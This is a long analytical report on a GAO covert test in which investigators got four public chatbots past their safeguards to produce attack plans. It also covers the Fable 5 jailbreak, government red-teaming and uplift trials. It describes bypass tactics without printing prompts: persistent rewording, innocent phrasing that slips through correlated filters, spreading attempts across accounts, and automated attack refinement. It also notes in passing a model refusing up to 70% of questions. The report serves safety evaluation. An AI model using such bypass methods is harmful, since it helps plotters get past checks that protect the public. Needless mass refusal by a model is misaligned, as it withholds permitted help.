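The report has a section of about four pages on the companies' views and GAO's evaluation of them. When GAO reviews a federal agency, the equivalent section covers the agency's comments, and the agency must by law tell Congress what it is doing about any recommendations. The four companies have no such duty, and because GAO made no recommendations, it has no list of promised fixes to check in a year.

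GAO wrote that AI providers "will continue to refine their safeguards" as the technology develops. Walsh told reporters that the companies had assured GAO they were concerned about misuse and were still researching it, but he repeated the report's conclusion that the technology can be dangerous in its current state.

GAO's tests from April and May support its conclusions about the spring, but they aren't enough to support a conclusion about the technology's "current state" in October or November. Some further support comes from GAO's December 2025 paper, which warned that nobody can fully secure an AI system, and from Anthropic's June statement, which amounts to the same admission from a developer. Both give good reason to think that someone could still get past the safeguards, but they provide little evidence about whether GAO's investigators could still do it in under 12 hours.

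### The count of 300 prompts

In a GAO video interview reported by FedScoop, Walsh described a second count. GAO had discussed more than 300 of its prompts with one company, whose representatives said that about a third had led to harmless answers, a third to refusals and a third to redirections, meaning replies that steered the user toward something less harmful. Walsh said this was "almost showing off their safeguards".

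He did not name the company, but it was probably OpenAI, because the number fits the 325 responses in OpenAI's letter. Another company could have received about as many prompts. If it was OpenAI, each third contained roughly 108 responses, and the three that broke its policy are too few to change the rounded fractions.

A count like this can be accurate and still be a poor guide to the outcome, partly because the total includes prompts that any chatbot should answer. Someone planning an attack has many innocent questions, such as when a public event takes place, and each harmless answer lowers the failure rate. If about 108 of the 325 responses were harmless answers to harmless questions, the three failures came out of about 217 risky prompts, which raises the rate from 0.9% to 1.4%. Both rates are low, but a tester could raise or lower the overall rate by asking fewer or more innocent questions.

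The company's count of refusals has a similar problem. Brinsa writes that the investigators began with prewritten prompts, which they took from academic research and from two organizations, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the nonprofit MITRE, and that these failed on all four platforms. If the company counted those prompts, some of its refusals came before the investigators began adapting their questions to the chatbot's answers.

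The count also depends on when the tester stops. Brinsa says GAO's rule was to end a test once the platform had produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without it. If two chatbots each give three bad answers that together complete a plan, one within 30 prompts and the other within 325, their failure rates are 10% and 0.9%. The second looks about eleven times safer, even though both users end up with the same plan.

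The second chatbot's advantage is delay. A test of less than 12 hours with 325 prompts allows an average of at most about two minutes and 13 seconds per prompt, so the investigators would have finished with the first chatbot in a little over an hour. Delay helps because some users give up and the company has longer to notice the account, but the extra time is useful only if the company acts before the user has the plan. The one suspension came too late, as did the deletions of chat history that, according to Brinsa, happened at two companies the day after testing. Those companies should be able to tell from their own logs whether the deletions were safeguards or errors, and publishing the answer would defend their products better than counting refusals.

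It isn't clear which of the 325 responses the plan came from. The three substandard answers may have contained most of the dangerous material, since a single chatbot answer can be long and detailed. In that case, ChatGPT failed seriously in only a few answers, and OpenAI would have a fairly narrow fault to fix. Or the plan may have been spread across dozens of answers that OpenAI's reviewers considered acceptable. The reviewers could then have graded every answer correctly and still missed the plan, because no single answer contained it.

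Brinsa favors something like the second explanation, arguing that OpenAI passes nearly all the answers when it grades them one at a time, even though the conversations as a whole gave GAO what it needed. He is probably right that grading single answers misses something, but OpenAI's figure doesn't show how much. To find out, someone with the transcripts could remove the three substandard answers and ask the same experts whether the rest still made a viable plan. If it did, OpenAI's policy would be allowing too much across a whole conversation, but otherwise better enforcement of the existing policy might be enough.

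OpenAI also graded the responses against its own policy, using its "current" expectations and presumably not those in force in the spring. GAO asked whether a person could probably carry out the plan. An answer can comply with a company's policy and still help someone do that, particularly if the policy allows general technical information that is easy to find elsewhere. The companies have a reasonable case for allowing it, because engineers, students and safety officials need it. So "three of 325" mainly measures how well ChatGPT followed OpenAI's rules, and is a weaker measure of how much it helped the investigators.

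### Whether newer models settle the matter

Google and OpenAI are right that the products have changed, and Anthropic's have too. Anthropic widely released Fable in June, according to *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026). Fable is a limited version of Mythos, a more advanced model to which Anthropic has tightly restricted access because of cybersecurity fears. If GAO finished its tests by the end of May, as press reports suggest, it can't have tested Fable.

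An "older" model, however, may have been current when GAO tested it and replaced since, or it may already have been out of date in the spring. The second would be a flaw in the study, but the first is more likely, since GAO used the ordinary consumer services and had picked them for their popularity in April. Companies often give free users a different model from paying customers, and Brinsa mentions no paid ChatGPT account, so the ChatGPT test may have run entirely on the free service. Even then, GAO would have tested what a great many people were using.

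If a company can dismiss a result because it has since replaced the model, it can dismiss nearly every published chatbot test. GAO took about half a year to publish, and even a much faster tester would often be a version behind. The age of the tests is a good reason not to treat GAO's findings as a measurement of today's products, but it isn't evidence that those products would do better.

The improvement would also have to be large. Suppose a plan needs three substandard answers, and each prompt in the spring had an independent 3 in 325 chance of producing one. A user who sent 325 prompts would then get at least three such answers about 58% of the time. If the company cut the failure rate to 1 in 325, that figure would drop to about 8%, but it would rise to about 32% for a user who sent 650 prompts.

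| Chance of a substandard answer | 325 prompts | 650 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 325 | 58% | 94% |
| 1 in 325 | 8% | 32% |
| 1 in 1,500 | 0.1% | 1% |

To keep the patient user's chance of success to about 1%, the company would need a failure rate of roughly 1 in 1,500, about one-fourteenth of the spring rate. These figures are only illustrative and again leave out suspensions and what users learn as they go. Still, a company could truthfully report that its new model fails a third as often while a persistent attacker keeps a fair chance of succeeding.

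Newer models are also more capable. A US official told the Associated Press that Mythos had identified vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government computer systems within hours during a test, Finley reports. That test is only loosely related to GAO's scenarios, because it was a cybersecurity exercise with a model that most people cannot use. But a more capable chatbot would probably make fewer mistakes of the kind GAO found, such as putting roads in the wrong place. So even if a new model's safeguards were harder to bypass, an attacker who did bypass them could be more dangerous.

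No outside party appears to have published a repeat of GAO's tests on the newer models. Brinsa fairly says of the companies' assurances that "Promises are not reruns". Outsiders can't repeat the tests exactly because GAO kept the prompts secret. A company that has gone through its own transcripts with GAO could give the same prompts to its new model, but this would be too easy a test. The investigators wrote their follow-up questions in response to the old model's answers, and a real user would adapt to the new model's answers.

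GAO is in the best position to run a second round of tests. Under its limit of 24 working hours per platform, testing all four again would take one investigator at most 96 hours, or about two and a half working weeks, not counting expert review. One more test per chatbot would still be far from enough to measure a failure rate. But if none of the four failed within the full 24 hours, the companies would have much better evidence of improvement than they have now.

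MediaPost's *Google, Microsoft, xAI To Send Models To U.S. Government For Security Review* reported in May that the three companies would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, early access to their models so that it could check for national security risks. Google makes Gemini and xAI developed Grok, so the agreement covers two of the four services GAO tested. According to Finley, President Trump signed an executive order in June creating a voluntary framework under which the government can vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before release.

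A month of early access could allow testers to make far more attempts than GAO did and to tell the company about a weakness before the public could exploit it. But the company knows about these tests, and the model has not yet been released. GAO's investigators tested the finished services, including the account checks and monitoring around the model, without the companies' knowledge. A model could do well in the Commerce Department's review even if the service that uses it suspends a plotter's account a day too late.

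## Why refusals did not stop the testers, and what other safeguard tests found

GAO's investigators encountered refusals on all four platforms but still obtained four plans. A refusal is only the first of several safeguards on a chatbot service. The later ones act at different times and use different information, so this section covers them in the order a user would encounter them.

### From refusal to referral

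The first safeguard is in the model itself. The developer trains the model on many examples of dangerous requests paired with refusals, until it declines similar requests too. The model learns a tendency to refuse rather than checking requests against a list of forbidden questions, and this tendency competes with a more heavily trained one to give users what they ask for. Walsh pointed to this tension in an interview reported by FedScoop, saying that the platforms are built to assist and that they assist good and bad users alike.

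In its December 2025 paper on malicious use, GAO distinguished safeguards that developers build into a system from those added through additional software. Much of that software consists of filters, which developers call classifiers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as smaller AI systems that run during a conversation, detect when a user asks for something potentially harmful or when the model starts to produce it, and then block the response. Because a filter is separate from the model, a user who persuades the model to answer still has to get the answer past the filter.

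The company can next remove an answer that has already appeared on the screen, and after that it can suspend the account. Finally, staff or software can review stored conversations for patterns of misuse, and the company can then ban the user or tell the police. Review is only possible if conversations are kept, which is partly why Anthropic requires 30 days' retention of customer data for Fable 5.

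A chatbot has to refuse within seconds, based on what the user has typed so far. Later safeguards can use more information. An employee who reads the log the next day, for example, can see where the whole conversation was heading, but by then the user may already have all the help they wanted.

False alarms are the main reason companies don't suspend everyone whose question sets off a filter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one conversation in 100,000 comes from someone planning violence, and that a filter catches 95% of those conversations while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. In ten million conversations, it would catch 95 of the 100 plotters but also flag about 100,000 innocent conversations, more than a thousand for each plotter caught. A company might accept blocking 100,000 harmless answers, but it could hardly suspend that many customers, let alone report them to the police,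 so those measures need more evidence and come later.

### What a chatbot can know about a user's purpose

Walsh explained the failures by saying that working out the morals or the cause behind a question is "currently beyond this technology". Brinsa makes a similar argument under the heading "The safeguard reads a signal the attacker writes". Whether a request is dangerous often depends on why someone makes it, and a chatbot has to judge that mostly from the user's own words. A person with bad intentions can lie without penalty. On this view, a refusal stops people who are honest about their plans or who give up easily, so it did not stop GAO's investigators, who were neither.

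People who sell dangerous goods have the same problem, but they have more ways to check a buyer. A chemical supplier can ask for a license, call the customer's employer or notice something odd about the order, and a false answer may be a crime. A chatbot service often has little more than an email address and perhaps a payment card. A refusal also barely delays the user, who can ask again a minute later.

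The argument is good, but it doesn't apply equally to every request. A service can decline some requests whatever the user's purpose, so lying about that purpose doesn't help. Anthropic does something like this for cyberattacks. Its filters block plainly harmful requests and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find security flaws, which a defender might also make. They also block some requests that Anthropic considers probably harmless, which it calls the "safety margin". Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and accepted that more legitimate users would have requests blocked.

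The difficulty of judging intent matters most when many people have a good reason to ask, as with the date of a public event or the location of a large building. Far fewer people have a legitimate use for instructions for a large bomb, so a service could withhold them from nearly everyone without affecting many legitimate users. According to Mascaro, one of the platforms in the bombing test at first refused to explain in detail how to build and detonate the device, but the investigators got around the refusal. Walsh's remark explains the chatbots' help with places and dates better than their help with the device, because a service can refuse to give bomb instructions whatever the user's intent.

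### The companies' reply

The companies don't claim that refusals are enough. In their letters to GAO they pointed to several layers of protection.

Anthropic had explained the reasoning in its June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, which is almost certainly the statement that GAO cites. It makes a narrower claim than Lichtenberg's summary suggests. According to the statement, every safeguard used in the industry is vulnerable to "non-universal" bypasses, which yield some information about cyberattacks in specific circumstances. A universal bypass would unlock a wide range of harmful help with one method. Anthropic wrote that no tester had yet found a universal bypass for Fable 5, but that someone probably would eventually.

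The statement was about hacking, so it is only indirect evidence about bomb plots. Still, developers would train refusals and filters for explosives in much the same way, and there is no obvious reason those safeguards would be harder to get around.

Anthropic calls its layered approach "defense in depth". It aims to keep ordinary bypasses narrow, make universal ones very hard to find, and monitor use closely enough to shut down a successful attack quickly. By this standard, a safeguard can be worth having even if a determined person eventually beats it, as long as doing so takes a lot of time or money and the company notices in the meantime. The standard is reasonable, but to apply it the company has to know how long an attacker needs and how fast its staff react.

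### What three imperfect layers can do

An illustrative calculation shows both the strength of layers and their limit. Suppose that a service has three safeguards in series, that each stops 70% of harmful attempts, and that they fail independently, so that getting past one makes it no easier to get past the next. The chance that an attempt gets through all three is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027,

or 2.7%. Three rather mediocre safeguards would together stop more than 97% of attempts. But a user can try again, and the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.973^*n*.

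| Attempts | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 10 | 24% |
| 25 | 50% |
| 50 | 75% |
| 100 | 94% |

Adding a fourth safeguard that also stops 70% of attempts would lower the chance for 100 attempts from 94% to about 56%. Keeping three safeguards but cutting the user off after ten attempts would lower it to 24%. To reach 24% without that cutoff, a company would have to raise each of the three safeguards from 70% to about 86%. Limiting attempts therefore matters at least as much as refusing them, and account suspension deserves more attention than it usually gets in discussions of chatbot safety.

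The limit has to apply to a person, but companies can mostly apply it only to an account. Someone who makes ten attempts from each of ten accounts is back to 100 attempts and 94%. A strict limit would also lock out some innocent people, such as a novelist or a chemistry teacher whose questions keep setting off the filters.

### When the layers fail together

The 2.7% figure assumes that the layers fail independently, which is probably the least realistic assumption in the example. The same company usually builds all the layers, writes one policy on what counts as harmful, and may train the model and the filters on similar examples. Wording that gets past one layer is then more likely to get past the next.

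The effect can be large. Suppose that 20% of attempts have such innocent wording that each layer stops only 10% of them, and that each layer stops 85% of the other attempts. Each layer still stops 70% overall, exactly as before. But the share of attempts that get through all three is now

0.2 × 0.9^3 + 0.8 × 0.15^3 ≈ 0.15,

or 15%, more than five times the earlier figure. Ten attempts would succeed at least once about 80% of the time, up from 24%. A user who learned to word every attempt this way would get through on 73% of tries.

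A company that tested each of the three layers separately would measure 70% each time and could easily conclude that its service was much safer than it was. It would find the problem only by testing all the layers together, as GAO did.

Safeguard layers are more independent when they use different evidence, because two filters that read the same message tend to make the same mistakes. A rule that counts how often an account has set off the filters doesn't depend on how innocent the latest message sounds, and neither does a check for one person using several accounts. Reviewing whole conversations rather than single answers also adds new evidence. But these are mostly the slower safeguards, so making the layers more independent also delays the company's response.

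### Tests with the companies' cooperation

Unlike in GAO's tests, the companies knew about most other government testing of their safeguards and helped with it. Between May and August 2025, OpenAI worked with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, on the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI supplied prototypes of its safeguards, versions of the models without guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to its monitoring models.

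A covert tester has none of this. With an unguarded model, testers can see what the safeguards are blocking, and with access to the monitoring they can tell which layer stopped a request. This helps them find weaknesses faster and tell the company which part to repair, but their success is weaker evidence of what a stranger with an ordinary account could manage. GAO's tests show what an outsider could get, but GAO saw only the service's replies and sometimes couldn't tell what had caused them, as with the deleted chat histories.

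Anthropic gave American and British government researchers similar access to Claude and to the filters that look for bypasses. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the testers built an automated system for improving attacks on the safeguards. The system turned a fairly weak bypass into a universal one, which Anthropic then used to strengthen its defenses.

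Such automation affects the calculation above because a person gets tired after a few dozen attempts, while software can make thousands. At 2.7% per attempt, almost any safeguard would fail against thousands of tries, and for that reason alone services need to limit attempts. However, the government testers had privileged access, and an outsider running such software against a public service would give the company many chances to notice.

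OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models in 2025. The Decoder reports that Claude was more prone to certain kinds of bypass than OpenAI's models. A model can resist one kind of attack well and another badly, so a ranking based on a few techniques may not hold for others. Both companies cautioned that these artificial stress tests don't necessarily reflect real use, and Anthropic acknowledged that its setup might have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage.

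The same exercise also tested whether the models made false statements. Claude avoided errors by declining to answer up to 70% of the time, which made it much less useful. Those refusals had nothing to do with weapons, but a developer who tried to block dangerous requests by making a model refuse more often, without improving its judgment, would also make it less useful.

### The bypass of Fable 5

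The best-documented case from 2026 concerns Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9. Before the release, the US government, the UK institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to get past its safeguards against cyberattacks. *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, reports that the safeguards were "bypassed within days".

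Researchers at Amazon had found one method. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says Amazon's chief executive and White House officials reportedly met soon afterward. On June 12 the government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the model off for everyone until the government lifted the order on June 30.

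Anthropic thought the reaction was out of proportion. Its first statement said the technique had found a few minor, known software flaws. Its fuller account at the end of the month added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models and found that several less capable ones could find the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration code. It concluded that the bypass had reached only into the safety margin and had not unlocked anything Fable 5 alone could do.

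Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The new filter flags harmless programming requests more often than the old one. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both versions and agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

Schneier and Anthropic can both be right, because Schneier is talking about how soon someone got past the restriction and Anthropic about how much it mattered. Still, outside researchers found a gap almost at once that thousands of hours of testing had either missed or left open. This is less surprising given that many more people can try a model after its release than before. It suggests that a company should expect to keep repairing its safeguards for as long as the model is on sale, and that a clean test result before release is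 a weak guarantee that they will hold.

The episode also led Anthropic to propose a common scale for the severity of bypasses, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has four criteria: capability gain (how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools), breadth (how many different harmful tasks it works for), ease of weaponization (how much skill and how many retries an attacker needs) and discoverability (how easily someone could obtain the technique).

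The scale is meant for cyberattacks, but GAO's results fit it fairly well. Capability gain would score low or moderate, since GAO conceded that the information was not new and stressed the time saved. Ease would score low because the investigators spent hours on skilled prompting. Discoverability would score high because GAO says its techniques were common. Breadth is hard to judge because GAO has not said whether a technique that worked on one platform also worked on another.

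That would probably be a moderate score, which seems too low for a plan to kill large numbers of people. None of the four criteria directly measures how harmful the resulting attack would be. A bypass that helps a bomb plot a little may deserve a faster response than one that helps a minor hack a lot, so a version of the scale for physical attacks would need a fifth criterion to measure that harm.

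### Scientists' tests on biological weapons

Scientists who questioned chatbots about biological weapons found a similar pattern. SFist's *Scientists say AI bots gave them advice on creating biological weapons* (2026), which summarizes New York Times reporting, says that chatbots sometimes contradicted their own warnings or gave out sensitive information after users applied known techniques for bypassing their restrictions. One expert compared the current protections to a "flimsy wooden fence".

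Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected publicly available information and did not enable real-world harm, though they acknowledged continuing risks. Like GAO's concession about its own four plans, this argument is fair for any single fact but less convincing for a collection of facts that a chatbot has selected, ordered and explained.

The scientists could tell for themselves whether an answer was correct, which gave them an advantage over GAO's investigators but also makes them poor substitutes for beginners.

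Experts also told the Times that a biological attack would still take significant expertise beyond a chatbot's instructions. This objection applies less to GAO's plans, because a plan that relies on firearms requires much less skill than working with a dangerous pathogen, which few people are trained to do. The biological tests concern a far worse outcome, but more people could attempt the attacks in GAO's tests.

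### Whether the strongest filters cover bombs and substations

The companies may protect against these dangers to different degrees. When Anthropic released Fable 5, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that guardrails would stop the model from answering certain types of questions, "including those related to cybersecurity and biology", and would pass them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's June statement also describes strong safeguards for cybersecurity "among others". Neither mentions explosives or the electrical grid.

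The evidence about OpenAI is just as inconclusive. CyberScoop says the British institute's work on GPT-5 was meant to prevent biological misuse, but describes this as keeping the model from giving step-by-step instructions for "bombs, chemical or biological weapons". OpenAI's filters may cover conventional bombs, or CyberScoop may have described the work loosely.

Companies probably keep their strictest filters for biology and cyberattacks and rely more on refusals and ordinary moderation for bombs and attacks on substations. This would make sense, because an engineered disease could kill far more people than a vehicle bomb and so justifies more false alarms.

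If the companies' strictest filters didn't cover the two scenarios, GAO's investigators never tested the companies' best defenses, and their success is weak evidence of how well those defenses work. In that case, the companies could also improve their safeguards fairly easily, at least for explosives, where a strict filter would inconvenience miners, demolition firms and some chemists but hardly anyone else. Substations would be harder because engineers, local planners and nearby residents all ask about them, and most of an attacker's questions would look like ordinary ones about equipment or maps.

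If the strictest filters did cover bombs, the results are more worrying, because a few investigators using common techniques got past them in less than 12 hours. The companies could settle whether bombs were covered by publishing which subjects those filters cover. Attackers would learn little from this, since they can already test which questions a chatbot blocks.

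## Experiments on whether AI help makes attackers more capable

GAO wrote that the chatbots had turned existing information into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". This is a claim about uplift, which is how much more a person can do with AI than with other available sources, such as a search engine.

To measure uplift, researchers compare how often a group with AI succeeds at a task with how often a similar group with a search engine does. They can report the difference between the two success rates or the ratio, which can give very different impressions. A rise from 1% to 3% triples the success rate but adds only 20 successes per 1,000 people who try, while a rise from 50% to 60% increases the rate by only a fifth but adds 100. Uplift can also mean time saved, which is what GAO claimed.

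GAO timed only the work with the chatbots, so "weeks or months" is an estimate, and the actual time saved could be much smaller or larger.

### What a fair comparison needs

To measure uplift properly, researchers would recruit people of similar skill and randomly assign them to do the same task with either AI or ordinary internet search. If people chose for themselves, the AI group might attract the more confident computer users, who would probably have done better anyway. Experts would then grade the results without knowing which group produced each one, since a judge who expects chatbots to be dangerous may grade AI-assisted plans more generously.

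The search group also cannot use AI, which is harder to ensure now that search engines put AI summaries above their results. Researchers usually block these summaries, so they are in effect comparing AI with the internet of a few years ago.

GAO's claim is a guess, but testing it would take fairly little work because the effect it describes is so large. Suppose four investigators used chatbots and four used search engines on the same scenario. If AI made no difference, there would be only a 1 in 70 chance that all four chatbot users finished before anyone in the search group. GAO could stop the search group after two working weeks, so the trial would take less than 370 hours of work. It would cover only one scenario and one kind of user.

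Trials need far more people to detect smaller effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 10% to 20%, a trial needs about 200 people in each group. Few uplift trials are close to that size.

### Trials of planning on paper

Early trials found that chatbots gave participants little help. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a chatbot from 2023. The chatbot made no significant difference to how viable the plans were. In 2024 OpenAI tested GPT-4 on 50 experts and 50 students and found that it improved their performance mildly at most. A year later, Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4 had improved results in a biology trial by a factor of 2.53, but this ratio is very uncertain because each group had only eight to ten people.

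*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) summarizes these trials and reports a much larger one, which is also the closest match to GAO's tests. Researchers from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights had 527 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Most had taken at least one college course in a relevant science but had not finished a degree in it. Each received a fictional attacker's life story, a target and a budget.

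One group spent six hours planning with an unreleased AI model, and two groups spent six hours planning with a search engine. One of the search groups then revised its plans with the model's help in a second session of four hours. At least two technical experts and two experts in terrorism or security then graded each plan without knowing whether AI had helped.

Only the radiological plans met the researchers' strict test for what they called material uplift. The model had to improve at least one measure of plan quality by at least 10% of its scale, and the improvement had to be statistically significant and appear in both new and revised plans.

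| Type of attack | Model's instruction rated expert-level | Average estimated chance of delivering the weapon, with AI | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | No |

For the nuclear plans, "delivery" meant obtaining and smuggling the material. Each percentage in that column comes from whichever of the two expert panels was more pessimistic.

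The chemical row is the most useful for interpreting GAO's result. Experts often judged the model's instruction to be as good as that of an experienced teacher with a PhD, but people who used the model did not produce materially better plans than people who used a search engine. A chatbot can therefore produce alarming, accurate material without adding much to what the user could already do.

The finding of "no material uplift" doesn't rule out a moderate effect, which the trial could easily have missed with about 45 people per group for each type of attack and a correction for testing many measures at once. The people who revised their plans got four extra hours as well as the model, and nobody revised a plan without it, so some of any improvement may have come from the extra time. Amazon was testing its own model, though it did report the unfavorable radiological result. It says the model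 no longer exceeded the limits after further training and better filters.

The search-only plans also cast some doubt on GAO's "weeks or months". Amateurs with a search engine handed in complete plans after six hours, although the organizers had already chosen the weapon and target for them. A complete plan isn't necessarily viable, and the experts in the Amazon trial thought even the average plan made with AI help would probably fail. If GAO is right that planning takes weeks, most of that time presumably goes into making the plan viable rather than writing a first version.

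### A written test with much larger gains

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that AI gave novices a large benefit on written and computer-based biology problems. The 57 novices worked with or without access to several leading models from 2025, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Their accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it. Novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests for which expert scores were available.

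The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer rather than the chance of one. The chance rose about three and a half times, which is still a large effect, and the whole interval is well above no benefit.

The assignment was less rigorous than in the Amazon trial. The researchers randomly assigned the 47 participants with science backgrounds, who did the long computer tasks, but the other ten alternated between working with and without AI. Those ten answered most of the written questions, so some results depend on very few people.

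AI gave no advantage on one task, where the search group scored 58% and the AI group 53%. The organizers had given participants the main scientific paper they needed. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to search for the right source, which AI would otherwise have helped with. If so, the result supports GAO's view that the chatbots help by finding and combining information that is already public. But this is only one task, and the organizers accidentally left out part of the instructions, so I wouldn't rely on it too much.

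### What happened in the laboratory

The best evidence on physical work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They put 153 people with almost no laboratory experience into a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Without being taught the techniques, the participants attempted tasks that model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off.

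Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to show that AI lowered success rates, and the trial was too small to rule out a benefit. The researchers had expected about 40% of people to succeed with AI and 19% without it. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

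The AI group did better on other measures. In growing cells, the easiest of the core tasks, 69% of the AI group succeeded against 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached each step but one. After the trial, they combined the results in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is therefore a modest benefit, but the data are also compatible with no benefit or with more than a doubling of the chance of success.

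### Why paper and practice give different answers

Laboratory work depends heavily on tacit knowledge, skills that are hard to put into words and that people learn by watching and doing. A chatbot can explain how to keep a sample sterile, but the user still needs practice to do it well. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because videos show the movements.

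Novices also have trouble noticing when a chatbot is wrong. In the laboratory trial, the AI group asked for its first materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. A mistake that would lose one mark on a written test can waste a week in a laboratory or stop the work completely.

Physical work also limits how much time AI can save. Suppose an attack takes six weeks to plan and another six to prepare. If AI cut the planning to half a day, the whole project would still take just over six weeks. The attacker would finish about twice as fast, even though the planning had become more than 80 times faster.

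Even expert grading is only a rough substitute for carrying out a plan. Gupta and colleagues compared their experts' estimates with records of real plots in which someone apparently meant to release a harmful agent. Attackers released the agent in 55% of the chemical plots, while the experts gave the AI-assisted chemical plans an 11% chance. For radiological attacks, the historical rate was 7% and the experts' estimate was 23%. The real plotters and the volunteers were different people with different aims, so the figures needn't match, but the gaps are a reason not to treat an expert's percentage as a forecast. GAO also relied on experts for the steps nobody could try, so those judgments have the same weakness.

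### From biology to bombs and substations

Nobody appears to have published a similar trial for homemade bombs or attacks on the grid, so any conclusion about GAO's scenarios has to rely partly on evidence from biology. The comparison is probably weakest for the two grid plans, because using a gun or a drone takes much less skill than making a virus, so more people with a good plan could carry it out. The laboratory failures would therefore understate the importance of AI's help in these attacks.

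But if an attack is easy, people can also plan it without AI. If 80% of people can complete a task with a search engine, AI can raise the success rate by at most 20 percentage points. AI should help most when the information is hard to put together and the physical work is easy, and it isn't clear that an attack on a substation fits that description.

Bombs are probably somewhere in between. Building one is physical work in which a beginner's mistake can be fatal, so I expect some of the laboratory trial's lesson about tacit knowledge to apply. But a bomb takes fewer steps, and its maker doesn't have to keep anything alive for weeks. I'm cautious about this comparison because the four weapon types in the Amazon trial differed. If uplift for chemical weapons doesn't predict uplift for radiological ones, results for biological weapons are a poor guide to uplift for explosives.

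GAO also used newer models, since it ran its tests in spring 2026 and the laboratory trial ended in August 2025. Better models would probably help novices more, but GAO's investigators had to get past safeguards that the laboratory participants never faced.

### Public information and the value of speed

The companies say chatbot answers reflect public information. On this view, a plotter who lost access to a chatbot would find the same facts elsewhere, and the added risk is small. The Amazon trial supports this view for three of its four weapon types, and the laboratory trial suggests that even good information often isn't enough.

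A company can take this argument too far by choosing a convenient baseline. Reflection, the developer of the AI model Beam, had 20 novices plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus using either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concluded that neither model gave novices material uplift. But the trial couldn't show that because it had no search-only group, and both models might have helped equally. Comparing a model with its rivals is a reasonable way for a company to learn what its own release adds. But if every company did this, each could truthfully report that it had added almost nothing while AI as a whole added a great deal.

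On the other reading, the speed and synthesis that chatbots provide are themselves the danger. ASIS, an association for security professionals, quotes Imran Ahmed of the campaign group CCDH as saying that a chatbot user can go "from a vague impulse to a more detailed, actionable plan" within minutes. Neither his claim nor GAO's figure shows how long the same user would need without a chatbot.

By speeding up planning, AI help could lead to more attacks even if it added no new facts and the plans were no better. Suppose that 1,000 people start planning an attack, and that each week 5% of those remaining give up or get caught. If planning takes eight weeks, about 660 finish it. If it takes half a day, nearly all of them do. With a weekly loss of 20%, which might be closer to the truth for impulsive people, only about 170 would finish the eight weeks. These numbers are invented, and everyone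 who finishes planning still has to prepare the attack, which gives them more time to change their minds.

Amazon's researchers gave everyone the same six hours and compared the quality of their plans. They didn't design the trials to test GAO's claim, which is about how long it takes to reach a given quality. But if AI reduced weeks of planning to hours, the people using it should have been far ahead after six hours, and for most of the weapons they weren't. This is fairly good evidence that GAO's figure doesn't apply to novices planning very difficult attacks.

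Chatbots may still save a lot of time for people who are good at using them, as GAO's investigators were, even if they save beginners little. In the written biology trial, models working alone often scored higher than novices using the same kinds of models, so the novices were not getting the best results the models could give.

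## Attackers and plotters who used chatbots

Unlike the uplift trials and GAO's tests, real cases show what people who meant harm asked chatbots for and what the companies did when they noticed. The evidence varies in reliability, from court rulings and a company's own logs to claims by unnamed sources.

### Tumbler Ridge and the banned account

The best-documented case is a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, injured about two dozen other people and shot herself.

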